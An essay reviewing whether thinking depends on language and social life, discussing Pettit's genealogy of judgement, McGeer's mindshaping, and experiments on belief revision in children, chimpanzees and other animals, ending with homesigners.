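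These "humanoids" resemble human beings in everything that doesn't depend on language, and they have to cooperate to survive. They then acquire a simple language, in which one of them can deliberately inform another by saying "lion" or "zebra". On the podcast Mindscape, Pettit argues that this could happen naturally, because other animals have the ingredients separately. A chimpanzee that wants a stick from the next cage will reach for it in front of its neighbour and rely on the neighbour to see what it wants. Vervet monkeys have different calls for different predators, but they don't seem to intend to inform anyone. The humanoids' language combines the chimpanzee's intention with the monkeys' signs.

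Pettit takes beliefs and desires to be states that guide the behaviour of any agent, however simple, so he would say the hare hunter has both. But he doubts that animals do anything *in order to* settle what to believe. A dog picks up new beliefs all the time as it runs across a field, but it doesn't stop to make up its mind.

The book covers six capacities, as O'Madagain sets out. The first three in the table concern knowledge, and the rest concern how people relate to one another. The right-hand column draws mainly on *Minds that Speak* (Pettit 2019), his abstracts for the lectures that led to the book.

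| Capacity | What it involves | Why talking creates a need for it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Checking whether the evidence supports a claim | Other people question or contradict what a speaker says |
| Reasoning | Checking whether one belief supports another | Speakers with different beliefs look for common ground |
| Percipience | Asking whether things are as they look | Speakers who argue from what they see have to allow for misleading appearances |
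| Endorsing norms and values | Standing by an aim even when one doesn't feel like it | Speakers tell others their aims, and the others come to expect them to act accordingly |
| Holding one another to those values | Urging people to do as they said, and blaming them if they don't | Speakers depend on others to keep their word |
| Engaging with one another as persons | Presenting oneself as someone others can rely on | Speakers want others to trust them |

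In each case Pettit argues that conversation would create pressure for the capacity, but he usually doesn't claim that conversation directly causes it. O'Madagain compares this to natural selection. A cold climate explains why thick fur spreads once some animals have it, but it doesn't produce the first thick coat.

### Where are the deer?

O'Madagain illustrates the argument about judgement with two hunters who disagree. With some details filled in, and with a step from Pettit's lectures about how speech affects belief, it goes like this:

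1. One hunter says the deer are in the valley, and the other says they are on the mountain.
2. They can't catch a deer without each other, so they have to agree on where to go.
3. Repeating their claims doesn't help. The hunter who favours the valley needs to mention something the other will accept, such as fresh tracks by the stream.
4. To do this, she has to work out what her evidence is and put it into words. If she has none, she has to go and look.
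5. After a few of these arguments she expects a challenge, so she looks for tracks before she says anything.
6. Her words are useful to others only if they show how she will act. If she said "valley" and then set off up the mountain, nobody would listen to her next time. So when she decides what to say, she also decides what to believe.
7. One day she hunts alone, and she still looks for tracks before she makes up her mind.

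The last step needs an explanation, since nobody is there to challenge her. On Mindscape, Pettit offers one that starts from questions instead of disagreements. Suppose someone further down the hill asks you what that animal is. You look up and answer "lion". You hadn't noticed the lion before, so your answer informs you as well. Once you find that answering questions is useful, you can start asking them yourself when nobody else does. Pettit thinks deliberate thinking is a social skill that a creature has learned to practise on itself. Vygotsky had a similar idea about inner speech.

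This account plausibly explains why creatures that talk would start to question themselves, but the motive for the last step isn't social. The humanoid questions itself because it does better when it knows where the lions are, and the hare hunter would likewise do better if it knew more about hares. O'Madagain concludes that there may be both a social and a non-social route to judgement, and he seems to have found both in his experiments with children and great apes.

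Pettit could reply that when the hare hunter looks again at a track, it is trying to find a hare, not to form a true belief. These aims do differ, but it's hard to see what in the hunter's behaviour would reveal the difference. The hunters who talk also have a practical aim, since they look for tracks because they want deer.

The third step is also less secure than it looks. Disagreement pushes the hunters to do something, but they could simply follow whichever is stronger, or split up and go hungry. The psychologist Hannes Rakoczy, in a commentary on the book, wonders how its "armchair genealogy" could be turned into psychology. A psychological version would have to explain, among other things, why these creatures respond to a disagreement by looking for evidence.

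### Does learning a word require already having the thought?

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a problem for the view that language makes thought possible. To learn the word "deer", a child has to connect it with deer. It seems she can do this only if she can already think about deer. If so, learning the word can't be what first enabled her to think about them.

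O'Madagain thinks this objection threatens theories on which words or sentences themselves carry the new thoughts. For example, Jill and Peter de Villiers argue that children become able to think about other people's beliefs by mastering sentences like "Sally thinks that the ball is in the box". Fodor would ask how a child could understand that sentence if she couldn't already think about what Sally thinks.

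Pettit's argument about judgement avoids this problem. His hunters could think about deer, valleys and mountains before they had words for them, and talking only gives them a reason to check what they think. But this means giving up the strongest version of the social view, because a creature that can think about deer before it has talked to anyone doesn't need conversation for its thoughts to be about something.

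### How a creature could try to get a word right

Pettit's interest in the social side of thought goes back to his work on Wittgenstein. In *The Common Mind* (1993) he defended social holism, the view that people depend on one another for the ability to think, and not just causally. In *Pettit's Wittgenstein* he rejects the picture of people as "mental loners", whose competence as thinkers doesn't depend on others even if they needed a childhood among people to bring it out.

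*A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (Pettit, 2023) gives the most detailed argument. Pettit asks how people can follow rules they can't define. Most of us can't define "game" or "tool", but we try to apply these words correctly and know that we may fail. He explains this ability by three practices he calls sensitisation, joint action, and teaching and learning.

A pigeon is sensitised to triangles when it learns to peck at triangular doors for food. Pettit is willing to say that the pigeon believes of a particular door that it is triangular. But the pigeon can't think about triangularity itself, so it can't *try* to get triangles right. In *Pettit's Wittgenstein* he distinguishes the question of what makes a representation right or wrong, which arises even for a simple robot, from the question of how a creature can guide itself by the difference. His social account answers the second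 question. So he can allow that the hare hunter's expectations are sometimes wrong, even though it has no company.

Joint action requires more than sensitisation. Humanoids who set out together to hunt a certain kind of animal have to think about the kind, not just the animal in front of them. Suppose they call animals of this kind "tigroos". Each might still use the word for whatever strikes it as a tigroo. If two of them disagreed, they could walk away, and like the diarist, neither would have any reason to think it had made a mistake.

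Teaching changes how an apprentice and her teacher respond to disagreement. Suppose the apprentice says "tigroo" and the teacher says the animal isn't one. They both assume that they are talking about the same kind of animal, so they conclude that one of them has made a mistake. Perhaps the apprentice was too far away, or perhaps the teacher's eyesight is failing. The easiest way to find out is usually to ask other people. After enough cases like this, they learn what tends to cause their mistakes and can watch for it without asking anyone else.

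On this account, the majority's opinion is evidence that something is a tigroo, but doesn't make it one. Pettit allows that an entire generation can be wrong. He mentions a suggestion that people in earlier centuries failed to see violet, which would explain why painters hardly used it before the 1860s. So he can say that a village that takes a cow for a horse is wrong.

For Pettit, however, what makes "tigroo" apply to one kind of animal and not another is closely tied to how competent people are disposed to use the word when nothing distorts their judgement. This view resembles the dispositional theories that Kripke attacked, and has the same difficulty specifying normal conditions. Pettit's contribution is to explain how creatures with such dispositions could recognise their own mistakes.

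Fodor's objection may also apply here. Pettit leaves open whether the humanoids could think about kinds before they had signs for them. If they couldn't, he must explain how "tigroo" came to name a kind that nobody could yet think about. He would do better to insist that joint action comes before the word.

In a footnote, Pettit considers a humanoid that learns to correct itself without help. It might notice that its responses vary, work out what interferes with them, and try to rely on them only when nothing does. For example, a humanoid that had always lived alone might learn that it misjudges the colour of fruit at dusk. Pettit says this is conceivable but not "robustly likely", meaning it would take some luck. This concession matters because a constitutive claim has to rule out even the lucky cases.

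### Giving up excuses

Tom is moving house on Saturday, and his friend Maya tells him whether she will help. Using a distinction that Pettit draws, we can sort what she might say by the excuses it leaves her if she doesn't turn up:

| What Maya says | Can she say she misread her own mind? | Can she say she changed her mind? |
|---|---|---|
| "I think I'm planning to come." | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm coming." | No | Yes |
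| "I promise I'll come." | No | No |

When Maya says "I think I'm planning to come", she is reporting on her own mind, and her report could be wrong. "I'm coming" is what Pettit calls an avowal. It expresses her intention rather than describing it, so she can't later claim that she described it badly. Each excuse she gives up leaves her worse off if she lets Tom down, which gives him more reason to believe her. People can avow beliefs too, as when someone says "It's going to rain" instead of "I think I believe it's going to rain".

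In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) makes commitments like these central to how people understand one another. On her "regulative view", when we credit someone with a belief or an intention, we also hold them to a standard, and people learn to shape their own minds to meet such standards. She thinks this is the main point of such thoughts, and that many philosophers and psychologists leave it out. They suppose that when Tom thinks "Maya intends to come", he is forming a hypothesis about a hidden cause of her behaviour, either by applying a theory or by imagining himself in her place.

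Suppose that on Saturday Maya stays in bed. Tom is more likely to ring her and ask where she is than to conclude that she had never really intended to come, though that conclusion would be enough if he cared only about predicting her. Maya may have a good excuse. If she doesn't, she will probably apologise, and next time she may set an alarm. Tom's complaint helps turn her into the reliable friend he took her for. McGeer makes a similar point about chess. If your opponent moves a rook diagonally, you tell him that rooks don't move like that, rather than trying to work out which strange rules he is following.

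McGeer uses this to explain why we normally take people's word for what they think. Maya makes up her mind to come, says so, and then tries to act accordingly, so she doesn't need to look inward to discover what she intends. If she fails, she keeps the authority to speak for herself as long as she is still willing to respond to criticism and do better.

McGeer also argues that her view explains why autistic and non-autistic people often find each other equally hard to understand. She holds that people understand one another well when they have learned to follow the same norms. But this mutual difficulty doesn't clearly favour her view, since a theory developed by watching non-autistic people would probably work badly for autistic people too.

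The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls his related account "mindshaping". Peters explains in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading* that Zawidzki uses the word for any process whose function is to make a mind match some model. It applies even to baby rats that learn what to eat from the smells on their mother's mouth. Zawidzki thinks people evolved the ability to ascribe beliefs and intentions because it helped them shape one another, and only later used it to discover what others already think. A raised hand might mean that someone is greeting a friend, hailing a taxi or calling a waiter, and the possibilities are in principle endless. If people learn to behave as their neighbours expect, there are far fewer possibilities to consider.

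### Can anyone shape a mind without reading it?

McGeer and Zawidzki agree that people read minds as well as shape them, but think shaping comes first. Peters argues that neither comes first, because each depends on the other to work well. He points out that people also use stereotypes to narrow down what someone is probably thinking, and that many stereotypes reflect how things already are. Tom's complaint makes just as much sense if he was trying both to read Maya's mind and to hold her to what he found, so it doesn't show that shaping comes first.

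Peters's main argument is that ascribing an intention to someone involves taking it to be true that they have it, which usually requires evidence. If Maya had sighed and looked at the floor as she promised to come, Tom might have doubted that she meant it. He would have been looking for signs of a state she was already in. McGeer could reply that the ascription is about the future and becomes true when Maya lives up to it. Peters thinks this may work when Maya ascribes an intention to herself, because she controls what she does. It is much less plausible when Tom ascribes one to her, because he doesn't control what she does.

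Peters also cites an experiment on littering that Miller and colleagues published in 1975. Some children heard repeatedly that they *were* tidy, and others that they *should be*. The children who heard that they were tidy dropped much less litter, and the change lasted. The others improved a little and then went back to littering as much as a control group. Peters infers that an ascription shapes someone more effectively if the person making it is convinced it is already true.

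The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the researchers decided which children heard which message. The results are better evidence of what the children took the adults to believe than of what the adults believed. They still support Peters's view that mindreading matters, but the mindreading involved is the children's. His other evidence is more direct. Teachers who were certain that a pupil was unusually able had more influence on that pupil than teachers who believed this tentatively.

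If Peters is right, the first people to shape one another's minds in this way must already have been able to detect some beliefs and intentions that nobody had shaped. This is a problem for the claim that shaping comes first, but not for the idea that shaping made people more rational. McGeer accepts that humans, like squirrels, naturally act more or less sensibly given their beliefs and desires. She says that shared norms transform this tendency, because people can state the norms, argue about them and regulate themselves by them. So on her view, as on Pettit's, a creature can come to have some beliefs without other people.

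### Which parts of agency need other people?

Pettit says his 2019 lectures are about the "constitutive dependence" of our mental capacities on speech and social life, but the claim he defends there is that speech *ensures* we have these capacities. Even if conversation would inevitably lead the humanoids to judge and reason, something else might do the same for another creature. Griffin made the same objection to Brandom, but Pettit largely accepts it. He says speech is perhaps not necessary for judgement, reasoning and perceptual consciousness, but is almost certainly necessary for making commitments, being a person and taking responsibility.

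If so, only some parts of full agency may need other people. Assessing and revising one's beliefs mostly takes judgement and reasoning, which Pettit thinks may be possible without speech. Answering for those beliefs belongs with commitment and responsibility. His constitutive claim is therefore strongest for answering, though there it may be true only by definition.

Pettit could still claim that *human* thinking consists in a social skill turned inward. On Mindscape, he says that language constitutes the capacity we think of as thinking. This claim about humans is compatible with his concession, just as one arch can consist of stone although another could consist of steel. It would go beyond the developmental claim, but it wouldn't show that a member of some other species couldn't think if it had lived its whole life alone.

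McGeer also goes beyond the usual developmental claim by arguing that adults continue to need correction. Without other people to complain, Maya might gradually stop keeping her word, and a castaway might become careless about evidence. But needing others to maintain an ability doesn't show that their involvement is part of what the ability is, just as a piano's need for tuning doesn't make the tuner part of the piano.

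It is harder to say whether a creature that had never dealt with anyone else could hold itself to a decision. On Mindscape, Pettit suggests that humanoids who had learned to make promises to one another would also make resolutions, and would berate themselves for breaking them. He thinks of this as the beginning of a conscience. A lifelong solitary creature might store nuts for the winter and hang the sack from a high branch because last year it ate them too soon. It would already be controlling its own future behaviour without help. But if it ate the nuts in November, it is unclear whether it would have broken a resolution or just changed its plan. After Maya had made a promise, Tom wouldn't accept the excuse that she had changed her mind. The solitary creature would have to refuse itself that excuse, and it would have a reason to, because eating the nuts early would leave it hungry in January.

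## Experiments with children and great apes

Pettit's hunters start looking for tracks because they contradict each other. If humans learn to check their beliefs in this way, young children should respond more to a disagreement than to conflicting evidence they find by themselves. And if conversation were the only way to learn to check beliefs, animals that can't converse shouldn't do it at all. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments relevant to both predictions.

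### Conflicting evidence and contrary partners

In the experiment on conflicting evidence, 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds saw two boxes with a reward in each. They looked through a window in the side of each box and chose a box. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second pair of windows. On some trials, lenses reversed which reward looked bigger. Participants could choose again straight away or first look in from the top.

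In the experiment on disagreement, 17 apes, 72 three-year-olds and 42 five-year-olds watched an experimenter put a reward into one of two boxes, while a partner watched from the opposite side. The partner then saw inside the boxes and chose first. On some trials, the reward had gone into a hidden hole and an identical one was in the other box, so the partner chose the box that the participant had good reason to think was empty. The participant could then look inside before choosing.

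| | Did they look inside more when two views conflicted? | Did they look inside more when a partner chose the other box? |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Yes | Little difference |
| Three-year-olds | Little difference | Yes |
| Five-year-olds | Yes | Yes |

When old and new evidence conflicted, participants tended to look first in the box that the old evidence favoured. They seem to have been comparing the two. The new evidence was the same whether or not it conflicted with the old, so someone who had forgotten the old evidence would have had no reason to search differently when the two conflicted.

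The evidence for a contrast between apes and three-year-olds is weaker. Neither experiment alone showed a reliable difference between the groups, and one appeared only when the researchers pooled the two experiments. The apes' change from one experiment to the other was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). The result for three-year-olds was much clearer (p < 0.001).

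The apes might have ignored their partners because they weren't paying attention. To check this, the researchers ran trials in which participants had no information of their own but could see that their partner did. Five-year-olds followed the partner's choice 91% of the time, three-year-olds 88% and apes 63%. So the apes were paying some attention, but 63% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. An ape that trusts its partner so little has little reason to doubt itself when they disagree.

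A later experiment, reported in the conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), supports this reading. Twenty-two chimpanzees chose a location and then saw a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzees could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when they couldn't see the evidence itself. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (p = 0.043). Chimpanzees can therefore learn something from a contrary choice. But they may be treating the competitor's choice as a source of information, as we treat a petrol gauge, rather than as a claim that they are wrong.

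Besides differing in whether the conflict was social, the two experiments from 2022 also differed in their task. One was about which reward was bigger, and the other was about where a reward was. Three-year-olds may simply have found the lenses confusing. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) point out in *Three- and 5-year-old children know their current belief might be wrong* that the children in the disagreement experiment hadn't chosen a box before their partner did, so they may not have made up their minds.

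Helming and colleagues therefore asked 36 three-year-olds and 41 five-year-olds to commit themselves first. A child looked into two boxes, one with a toy dog in it and one with a toy fox, and pointed to the dog. A puppet then looked and declared that it was definitely that box, or definitely the other one. The child could now stand on tiptoe and look again at something she had already seen. This table counts the children who looked again more often in one condition than in the other:

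| | More after disagreement | More after agreement | Equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| Five-year-olds | 10 | 5 | 24 |

The overall effect was statistically reliable, but many children acted the same way whether the puppet agreed or disagreed, partly because the experimenters had encouraged extra looks and many children took them even when the puppet agreed. After a disagreement, children were also more likely to begin with the box the puppet had chosen. Helming and colleagues infer that the children knew their own belief might be wrong. Some may have doubted themselves, but a child who was sure of her answer might also look out of curiosity about what the puppet had seen.

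If the researchers' interpretation is right, it matters for Davidson's claim that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief can be false. The same three-year-olds failed the standard tests of that understanding, which use questions about someone else's mistake or the child's own past mistake. They could apparently doubt their current beliefs before they could correctly answer questions about false beliefs.

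The children's results fit the developmental claim, since three-year-olds responded to disagreement but not to conflicting views. But they don't show that experience of disagreement caused the later ability, because five-year-olds also have better memories and have seen more lenses. A more convincing test would give some three-year-olds several weeks of extra practice in settling disagreements, then check whether they did better with the lenses than children who had spent the time on something else.

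### Can chimpanzees tell good evidence from bad?

An animal could look again whenever it felt unsure without having any idea which clue was better. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested for more than this in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), published in *Science*. They worked at a sanctuary in Uganda with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. In all five experiments, the chimpanzees had to find food in a box:

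1. The chimpanzee saw food in one box through glass, which was a strong clue, and heard something rattle in another, which was a weak one. It chose a box after each clue. Sometimes the strong clue came first and sometimes the weak one.
2. The procedure was the same, but the rattle was now the strong clue. The weak clue was a trail of food leading to the other box.
3. There were three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none. The experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, and the chimpanzee chose between the other two.
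4. The chimpanzee heard a sound from one box, saw food in the other and chose. Then it heard the first box again. Either the experimenter repeated an earlier rattle, which added nothing, or another piece of food dropped in.
5. The chimpanzee got a weak clue about one box and a strong clue about the other, and chose. The experimenter then discredited the strong clue or left it intact. If the clue was a rattle, she took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. If the clue was food seen through blurry glass, she revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear pane.

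The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with what several simple habits would produce. For the first two experiments, the predictions are:

| What the chimpanzee does | Strong clue, then weak | Weak clue, then strong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its first choice | Stays | Stays |
| Follows the latest clue | Switches | Switches |
| Follows whichever clue is most striking | Stays | Switches |
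| Adds up the evidence | Stays | Switches |

The chimpanzees switched much more often when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports p < 0.001 for each of these two experiments, with 15 animals. The difference is evidence that the chimpanzees weren't just sticking with their first choice or following the latest clue. The rattle was the weak clue in one experiment and the strong clue in the other, so a chimpanzee couldn't succeed just by trusting rattles or by ignoring them.

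But an animal that noticed only the most striking clue would have behaved the same way. The other three experiments address this. In the experiment with three boxes, the box with the strong clue was removed, so an animal that had noticed only that clue would have had to guess. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they had kept track of it. In the fourth experiment, seeing the food was always the most striking clue, yet the chimpanzees were more likely to abandon the box where they had seen it when a new piece of food dropped into the other box than when the experimenter only repeated a rattle.

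In the fifth experiment, the chimpanzees switched more often after the stone than after the leaf, and more often after the picture than after the clear pane. According to the abstract, the experiment tested 22 animals, the result was again significant at p < 0.001, and the effect was about equally strong for sights and sounds. The researchers also ran trials with the stone or the picture but no earlier clue, to model separately how these objects affected choices.

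The researchers also guarded against simpler explanations. On some trials the chimpanzee got only one clue and received its reward for its first choice, so it had a reason to take that choice seriously. Coders who didn't know which box had the better evidence judged which box was closer to the animal, in case the experimenter had unintentionally pushed one forward.

Together these experiments make a good case that chimpanzees weigh evidence. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* quotes two researchers from outside the project, Brian Hare and Christopher Krupenye, who were both impressed. Krupenye thinks the chimpanzees have a fairly complex awareness, but he is agnostic about the form of their thoughts, which might be pictures.

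### Doubting the clue or just changing the belief

Most of the published criticism concerns the stone and the picture. Philosophers distinguish two ways new information can count against a belief. If Amy tells you it's raining and you look out at a dry street, you have *overriding* evidence, which supports the opposite belief. If you learn instead that Amy often makes things up, you have *undermining* evidence, which gives you a reason to stop relying on what she said but doesn't show whether it's raining. Responding to undermining evidence seems to require thinking about how good one's evidence is.

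Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, argue that existing studies don't show that animals have such thoughts. One of their examples is Akiko Takaoka and colleagues' experiment with dogs. A person pointed correctly to hidden food, then began to point to empty containers as well. When she later pointed correctly again, the dogs tended not to follow her, though they did follow a new person. The dogs may have judged her unreliable, or they may just have come to associate her pointing with disappointment after repeatedly following it and finding nothing. Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem. If an animal learns that a source is bad through repeated bad experiences with it, we can't tell whether the animal has assessed the source or acquired an aversion to it.

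In a footnote, they suggest that much the same complaint arguably applies to Schleihauf's chimpanzees, because the new evidence overrode the old rather than undermining it. The chimpanzee believed there was food in the box and now believes there is a stone in it, but it changed its mind without thinking about the rattle.

The leaf makes this less convincing. A leaf is no more like an apple than a stone is, and it came out of the same box, so a chimpanzee that just replaced *food* with *whatever came out* should have switched as readily for the leaf. But a stone explains the noise and a leaf doesn't, so the chimpanzee must have connected the object with its earlier clue in some way. This doesn't show that it thought of the rattle *as evidence*. Each chimpanzee also had several trials, so it could have learned along the way to switch when it saw a stone, which is why Niederl and Virányi want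 animals to solve such problems on the first trial.

Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tried to test responses to undermining evidence more strictly, with 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the location of a reward correctly, and another did so only half the time. Both first used one signal, such as crouching by a screen, and later switched to others, such as making a sound. Participants who had concluded that the second person was unreliable should have been wary of her new signal from the start. None of the three species made this distinction. They followed both people less over time, which might be a response to uncertainty in general.

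*Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that adults distinguish between reliable and unreliable sources. Somewhat older children may do so too. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, describe an experiment by Celeste Kidd and colleagues with children aged three to five. An experimenter promised the children exciting art supplies and either brought them or failed to. She then offered the children a second marshmallow if they could wait without eating the first. Those she had let down gave up after about three minutes, while the others waited twelve on average. The marshmallow task was new to the children, so they had carried something over from the broken or kept promise, though it might have been a bad feeling about the experimenter rather than a judgment that she was unreliable.

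The two-year-olds had had two years of some exposure to language and other people, yet they did no better than the pigs at identifying the unreliable person. This is hard to explain if such exposure is enough to produce that ability. If social life does teach humans to assess their sources, it takes more than two years.

### More than one route to judgement

O'Madagain thinks his experiments both support and undermine Pettit's genealogy. The children's results suggest that disagreement pushes humans to look for evidence. The apes' results suggest that the search for food can push another species to do the same, so he thinks there is a non-social route to judgement as well as a social one.

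These results make it hard to see how conversation could be necessary for sensitivity to evidence. But great apes grow up with mothers and live in groups, and the ones in these experiments also deal with people. Someone who thinks that beliefs require a history of *some* kind of interaction can therefore accept every result with apes. The experiments count against versions of the social view that require talking, such as the one behind Brandom's sharp line between speakers and other primates, unless those versions set the standard for thinking higher than tracking evidence. The experiments don't show what a chimpanzee could do if it had never met another animal, and nobody could ethically test this.

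Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees were more likely to take the safe reward if they hadn't seen where the food went, as you'd expect from an animal that grasped that it might be wrong. Davidson could still reply that an animal can be more or less confident without any idea of what it would be for its belief to be false. This choice is better evidence than the infants' long looks, because the animal gives up a chance at a larger reward, but it doesn't rule out his reply.

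### Adults reasoning alone and together

Other people may improve reasoning even if it can start without them. The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you can see A, D, 4 and 7. You have to work out which cards you must turn over to test the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other." Most people choose A, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

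In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a puzzle of this type to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% got it right, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. The discussions themselves seem to have helped, because the difference is too large to explain just by groups being more likely to include somebody who knows the answer. If 9% of students can solve it alone, the chance that a group of six contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁶, so only about 43% of groups would be expected to get it right even if every solver persuaded the rest of the group.

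An experiment that Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues published in 2016 suggests why. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they judged arguments presented as other people's, but one of these was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had given a few minutes before. They were also more likely to reject it if it was for a wrong answer. They could find the flaw but hadn't looked for it when they made the argument.

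The results with Wason's puzzle fit McGeer's idea that adults continue to need correction. They are less helpful to Pettit's account of how a social skill turns inward, since the participants had been arguing with people all their lives and still weren't very good at arguing with themselves. The results don't test the constitutive claim, because all the participants had grown up with other people, including the few students who solved the puzzle alone.

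### Is tracking evidence the same as judging?

Defenders of the social view can reply that the chimpanzees follow the evidence without taking themselves to be *right* to follow it. Melis and Blakey attribute a view of this type to Brandom and McDowell, among others. These philosophers allow that adults often form beliefs without thinking about their reasons, but they count such beliefs as rational only if the believer could later ask whether the reasons were good. Children struggle to explain why they believe things until they are about five or six.

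Melis and Blakey reply that the gap between following evidence and assessing it is smaller than this suggests. Suppose a new colleague, Sam, says he'll come to a meeting, join you for lunch and send you a document, but does none of these things. Each time, you change your belief about where Sam is or what he has done, which takes no reflection. Eventually you notice that the false beliefs all came from Sam, and you don't rely on his next promise. You have then assessed some evidence as poor, using only the ability to change your beliefs and to generalise. They argue that a child could do this before she could say what evidence is or why she doubts Sam.

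If they are right, the same process could work without someone like Sam. The hare hunter might find that what looks like a hare at dusk is usually a stone, and stop trusting its eyes at dusk. But a defender can accept all of this as a history of how reflection develops and still deny that the earlier stages are rational. Melis and Blakey answer that a different kind of mind would need new mechanisms. This seems too quick, because existing mechanisms might combine to form a new kind of mind, just as parts that nobody can ride combine to form a bicycle.

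We could assess the defender's reply more easily if we had signs that a creature treats some responses as correct and others as mistaken. Young children give such signs by objecting when others do things wrong. In experiments that Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Tomasello published in 2008, an adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a wrong move. In control trials, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when the move was wrong, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. Because the movement was the same in both cases, dislike of the movement can't explain the difference.

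Children apply norms to claims as well as to games. Rakoczy and Tomasello reported in 2009 that when someone's action doesn't match what another person has said, three-year-olds criticise the person acting if the speaker was giving an order, but criticise the speaker if the speaker was describing the action. They seem to grasp that assertions should be true, and they do so before they can give reasons for their own beliefs.

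In a 2022 study, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. The children learned the rules of a sorting game and then watched another child play. In all eight societies, they intervened more often when the other child appeared to break the rules than when the child followed them, but how often they intervened, and in what way, varied between societies.

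It's less clear that children get this from being held to norms themselves. Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds who saw an adult do something once, without any sign that it was the proper way to do it, later objected when somebody else did it differently. Nobody had taught them that rule or corrected them for breaking it. They may still have learned the general habit, since they had grown up among people who constantly correct children. But they inferred a norm when nothing in the situation required one, which suggests that part of the tendency isn't learned.

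Chimpanzees show much less of this. In a 2012 study by Katrin Riedl and colleagues, dominant chimpanzees given the chance to punish a thief did so when it had taken their own food, but not when it had taken another chimpanzee's, even a relative's. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues found a possible exception in 2015. Chimpanzees watched films of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant far longer than films of nut-cracking, hunting or fights between adult males. But they didn't generally become more agitated, and they may have looked longer only because the scene was unusual.

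Chimpanzees who don't enforce norms may still understand them. Kaufmann (2026) makes a similar objection about cooperation in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*. Rakoczy and Tomasello hold that only humans share intentions, but Kaufmann argues that chimpanzees who could cooperate may prefer to act alone, and that those of the Taï Forest do hunt as a team. How far these hunts depend on a common plan is disputed, since several chimpanzees could each chase the same monkey for themselves. With norms, too, a chimpanzee might notice another's mistake but have no interest in correcting it.

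So correcting others is good evidence that a creature has norms, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it doesn't. It is no evidence about a creature that has always lived alone, since that creature has nobody to correct. To test the defender's reply, experimenters would have to look at how a creature treats its own reasons.

Niederl and Virányi propose an experiment in which an animal can reach food through a clear tunnel or an opaque one. The animal learns separately about the food, the tunnels and a human competitor. The opaque tunnel is an advantage only when the competitor is watching. If the animal prefers the opaque tunnel the first time the competitor watches, it can't have learned to do so from earlier rewards. It would apparently have understood that one fact can change what another fact is a reason for.

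That test needs a competitor, and it involves reasons for acting rather than for believing. Another test could combine O'Madagain's lenses with Blakey and colleagues' design. An animal would first find out alone, by choosing badly, that a certain window makes small things look big. It would then see through the same window in a different task, perhaps one where it has to judge how wide a gap is before jumping across for food. If it checked the gap from another angle on the first trial, before the window had misled it about any gap, it would be treating the window as a poor source of evidence and not just avoiding a disappointing box. A defender of the social view who still denied that the animal was judging should be able to say what else it would have to do. If the only answer is that it would have to justify itself to somebody, the denial is true by definition.

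## People who grew up or live without language

The children in those experiments had been talking with adults for years, which many deaf children can't do. At least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who rarely know a sign language. If nobody around a deaf child learns one, the child may reach adulthood without a language that other people share. A few hearing children have grown up in almost complete isolation, and some adults lose their language after a stroke. All these people resemble the lifelong solitary in some respect, but they have had more company than a lifelong solitary would.

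### Gestures with one fluent user

Deaf children without a sign language often invent their own gestures, which linguists call homesign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four Nicaraguans aged 26 to 35 who still communicated this way. Homesign can have some of the structure of an established language, including regular ways of forming gestures and a grammatical subject. But a homesigner's relatives don't fully share the system, and they use the gestures with the homesigner but never with each other.

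A homesigner is therefore rather like Ayer's Crusoe, who invents words for the birds on his island. It's doubtful whether a homesigner has the group of fellow rule-followers that Kusch requires. Yet homesigners seem to treat their gestures as capable of failing. Begby notes in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023) that they settle on a small stock of stable gestures, get the other person to look at the right thing, and repeat or change a gesture if that person doesn't seem to understand it.

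That last habit also shows how they differ from Crusoe. A daughter can see from her mother's blank look that a gesture hasn't worked, but Crusoe couldn't learn that from a bird. If the gesture was about a pot they can both see, mother and daughter are triangulating in Davidson's sense, even without a shared language. So homesigners can't show whether someone could think without triangulation.

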